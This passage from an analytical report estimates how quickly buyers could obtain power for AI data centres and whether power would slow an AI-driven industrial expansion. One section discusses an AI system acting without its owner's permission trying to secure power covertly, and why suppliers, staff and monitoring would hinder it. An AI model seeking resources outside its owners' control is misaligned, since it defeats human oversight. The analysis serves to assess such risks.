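The chip figures use Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2. Its first 110,000 GB200 chips had 239 MW of IT power, or 460 chips per megawatt. In June 2026 the site's 946 MW supported as much computing as 1,112,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or about 1,175 per megawatt. After six months, the buyer could therefore run almost twice as much computing as the original 100,000-chip Colossus cluster.

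xAI's record suggests that the middle figures are reasonable, since Colossus 2 passed 900 MW of IT power in a little over 15 months. A newcomer would start more slowly because it has no supplier like Solaris holding turbines for it, but it could catch up by working at several sites at once.

Power plants would be a small part of the cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. At that price, 2,000 MW would cost around $76 billion. The power plants to supply it would cost about $10 billion.

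### Other kinds of buyer

Buyers with less choice or more authority would get very different amounts of power from the same routes. The figures for these buyers are also the author's estimates, and those for a government could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Most likely IT power (MW) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new large buyer | 40 | 150 | 600 | 2,000 |
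| One of five such buyers starting together | 10 | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| A government with emergency powers | 150 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| An actor without legal standing, or one that needs secrecy | 0 | Under 5 | Under 20 | Under 50 |

**Five competing buyers** would have to share the same mobile turbines, stalled projects and old grid connections. In the first six months, each would get little more than a fifth of what a single buyer could, because higher prices would bring only a few more machines onto the market. Competition reduces each buyer's supply less after two years, because about half the power then comes from equipment made in factories that are still expanding. In this estimate, each buyer gets about 60% of the new engines and fuel cells it could have had alone.

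A similar contest has already begun. Microsoft signed agreements for more than 5 GW of onsite capacity between January and early September 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, which had been the most reluctant of the large companies, plans 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one Texas campus. Thomas now counts Anthropic among the largest buyers. If several of these companies decided they needed an extra gigawatt by next summer, the figures for one new buyer would be too high.

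**A government** could change the rules as well as spend money. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the federal government put its orders ahead of other customers'. It could also ask Congress to waive permits, or it could order other electricity users to cut their demand. *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the research organization RAND as saying that executive and legislative action together could speed up the process dramatically if the government "really wanted to pull out all the stops".

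The estimate assumes that the government fits out about ten bitcoin mines in six months, each with around 100 MW of IT power. After two years, it has taken over most US mines, which provide about 3 GW of IT power. It has also claimed a third of the 40 GW of onsite generation that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect by 2028, which adds about 9 GW. Most of this power would otherwise go to other companies, and emergency powers would do little to speed up work such as welding pipelines, testing breakers and casting turbine blades. Taking spare generators from hospitals or utilities would also risk blackouts elsewhere.

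**An actor without legal standing**, such as a criminal group or an AI system acting without an owner's permission, would benefit much less from money than a company does. A seller of large turbines needs a customer that can sign a contract and pay deposits, and the manufacturer's technicians have to visit the machines for years afterwards. A gas company needs a delivery point and a creditworthy buyer. A 50 MW plant would burn more than 20 truckloads of gas a day, so it would depend on suppliers and drivers who could stop work or alert the authorities. The plant would also need electricians and control engineers, who are hard to hire even for companies that advertise openly.

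Such an actor could get more power by working through a lawful company, but that company would face the same permits and queues as any other buyer. Its staff, lenders, suppliers and insurers would each see some of the project, and any of them could withdraw. The figures in the table assume that the actor gets no substantial help from any of these parties. They are guesses at an upper limit, because there is no public example to measure.

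### How outsiders count turbines

Outsiders have repeatedly worked out how much power a company was generating, as the Southern Environmental Law Center did from aircraft at Colossus 1. Cleanview commissioned satellite images of xAI's sites, which showed turbines in place and foundations for many more. At another company's site in Ohio, Thomas could see 18 of the 32 planned engines in images from May 2026.

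Images alone can't show whether a machine is running, so analysts compare them with other evidence. For June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. SpaceX's stock market filing implied at least 830 MW for the chip servers alone. The three figures measure slightly different things, but they are close enough to rule out a large error.

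Paperwork often reveals a plant before anything is visible. Air permits list the number and model of the turbines, and pipeline companies file their routes with regulators. Cleanview combines these records with utility and stock market filings, and now updates its list of plants daily. These cases show that outsiders can measure a known plant well. They are weaker evidence of how soon outsiders would find an unknown one, because in every case the analysts already knew where to look.

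### Would power slow an AI-directed expansion?

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI systems able to run factories and robots could make the physical economy grow many times faster than it does now. In this scenario, AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year.

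In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such growth could be. Binder uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel and electricity it takes to make a machine tool. Binder then replaces the human workers with robots and computers and calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. In this calculation, output doubles roughly every year once the economy has shifted from consumer goods to machinery, metals and construction.

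Binder's results also support the argument that power would slow the start of this expansion. It has four premises:

1. AI and robots can do nearly all the work, so a shortage of people no longer limits production.
2. With today's methods, producing more goods takes more energy.
3. The expansion can't get enough energy by diverting it from other uses.
4. New power plants need a lot of equipment and take time to build.

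If all four hold, physical output can't grow much faster than the energy supply for long.

The first premise is an assumption about future AI, and Binder says current systems are not close to it. The second is sound in the short run, though better designs could reduce the energy needed for each product.

How fast electricity supply can grow depends partly on how large the energy industry already is. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* (2026) finds that output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what a fast-growing economy would need. Electricity and other utilities are already a large part of the economy, so there is less room to shift resources toward them. They are the slowest-growing of the key industries, taking 4.3 years to double if equipment runs for its usual hours and 2.4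 years if all equipment runs around the clock.

Construction time, the fourth premise, removes most of that gain. A delay of four to six months between investing in new equipment and using it raises the doubling time from 2.4 years to about four. The second doubling takes only about two more years because by then the economy has many more factories that make power equipment. If half of all output goes to investment and the average delay is six months, utilities take about six and a half years to quadruple. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years, unless the energy needed per product falls sharply.

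Today's waits of several years for large turbines and transformers are much longer than the delays in Binder's model. But most of the turbine wait is time spent in a queue behind other orders, and a company that could quickly build more factories would shorten it. Doubling US electricity supply in four years would still mean adding an average of about 117 GW a year, nearly eight times the 15 GW of firm capacity the grid now gains each year.

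### The reply from small machines

An expansion could start at a few sites rather than across the whole economy, using engines, fuel cells and old grid connections, and build its own power equipment as it grew. The estimates above support this for the first stage. A lawful, well-funded company could get enough power for a large robot factory within months.

Starting small causes less delay than it might seem. In a simple version of Binder's model, investors put a share of the economy's output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. With only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Similarly, if a project's power doubles every year, starting with a quarter as much puts it only two years behind.

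Small machines ease the limit less once the expansion reaches hundreds of gigawatts. At that size it would need many more engine factories, gas wells and pipelines, and would run into the same limits on workers and materials unless robots had removed those too. A table with 71 industries also can't show a shortage of a single product, such as single-crystal turbine blades, because it includes them in a much larger total for metals or machinery. Piston engines don't need these blades, so they are a better basis for this reply than small turbines.

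Solar panels are a more ambitious answer. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, also by Binder, calculates how long a power source must run to produce the energy needed to build it, including the energy used by its suppliers. For an economy that runs on today's solar panels, this takes 1.6 years, far longer than for steel or machine tools. Much of a panel's weight protects it outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs a light system that only has to last a year and finds that it could double in ten days to a month, even after counting the factories, cables and delays.

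That design is of little use for estimating power over the next 24 months, because it needs abundant robot labor and a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. It does suggest that power is a temporary limit for a very advanced economy.

In the version of the model that runs on today's mix of energy, the economy can double in about seven months at best. Unlimited energy would shorten that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. With today's solar panels in place of fossil fuels, doubling takes about 17 months.

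All these figures are upper limits on growth, and actual growth could be much slower. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A forum user who reposted it thought the work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but showed very little about how likely it is. Binder accepts that regulation could slow it, but doubts that every country would refuse it for long.

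### Whether chips or power run short first

Companies that already buy chips in large numbers will probably run short of power before anything else over the next two years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Crusoe had the same problem when it ordered turbines from Boom Supersonic. Bye, writing around 2025, also thought power was more likely than chips to limit the largest data centers. Bye expected onsite plants to need three to five years of planning, but xAI has since built one much faster.

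A buyer that has power but no place in the chip makers' queue is limited by chips instead. The government in the estimate above would need about 5.5 million recent chips to use 12,000 MW of IT power, and would have to take most of them from companies that had already ordered them.

For an AI-directed expansion, chips may become the tighter limit after the first few doublings. In the comments on *AI industrial takeoff part 1 maximum growth rates*, one commenter thought it plausible that even heavy spending couldn't quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder replied that chip production is a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could grow by drawing resources from elsewhere. Even with robots and computing ten times as expensive, the model economy doubles in just over two years.

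The commenter's objection is about time rather than cost, and Binder had not yet studied chip factories separately. In later work on solar power, Binder accepts that chips and robots need longer supply chains than energy and could limit growth more. An engine factory can use ordinary iron and steel, and there are many ways to generate electricity, but advanced chips have no comparable substitute. Power will therefore probably run short first, but the chip shortage will probably last longer.
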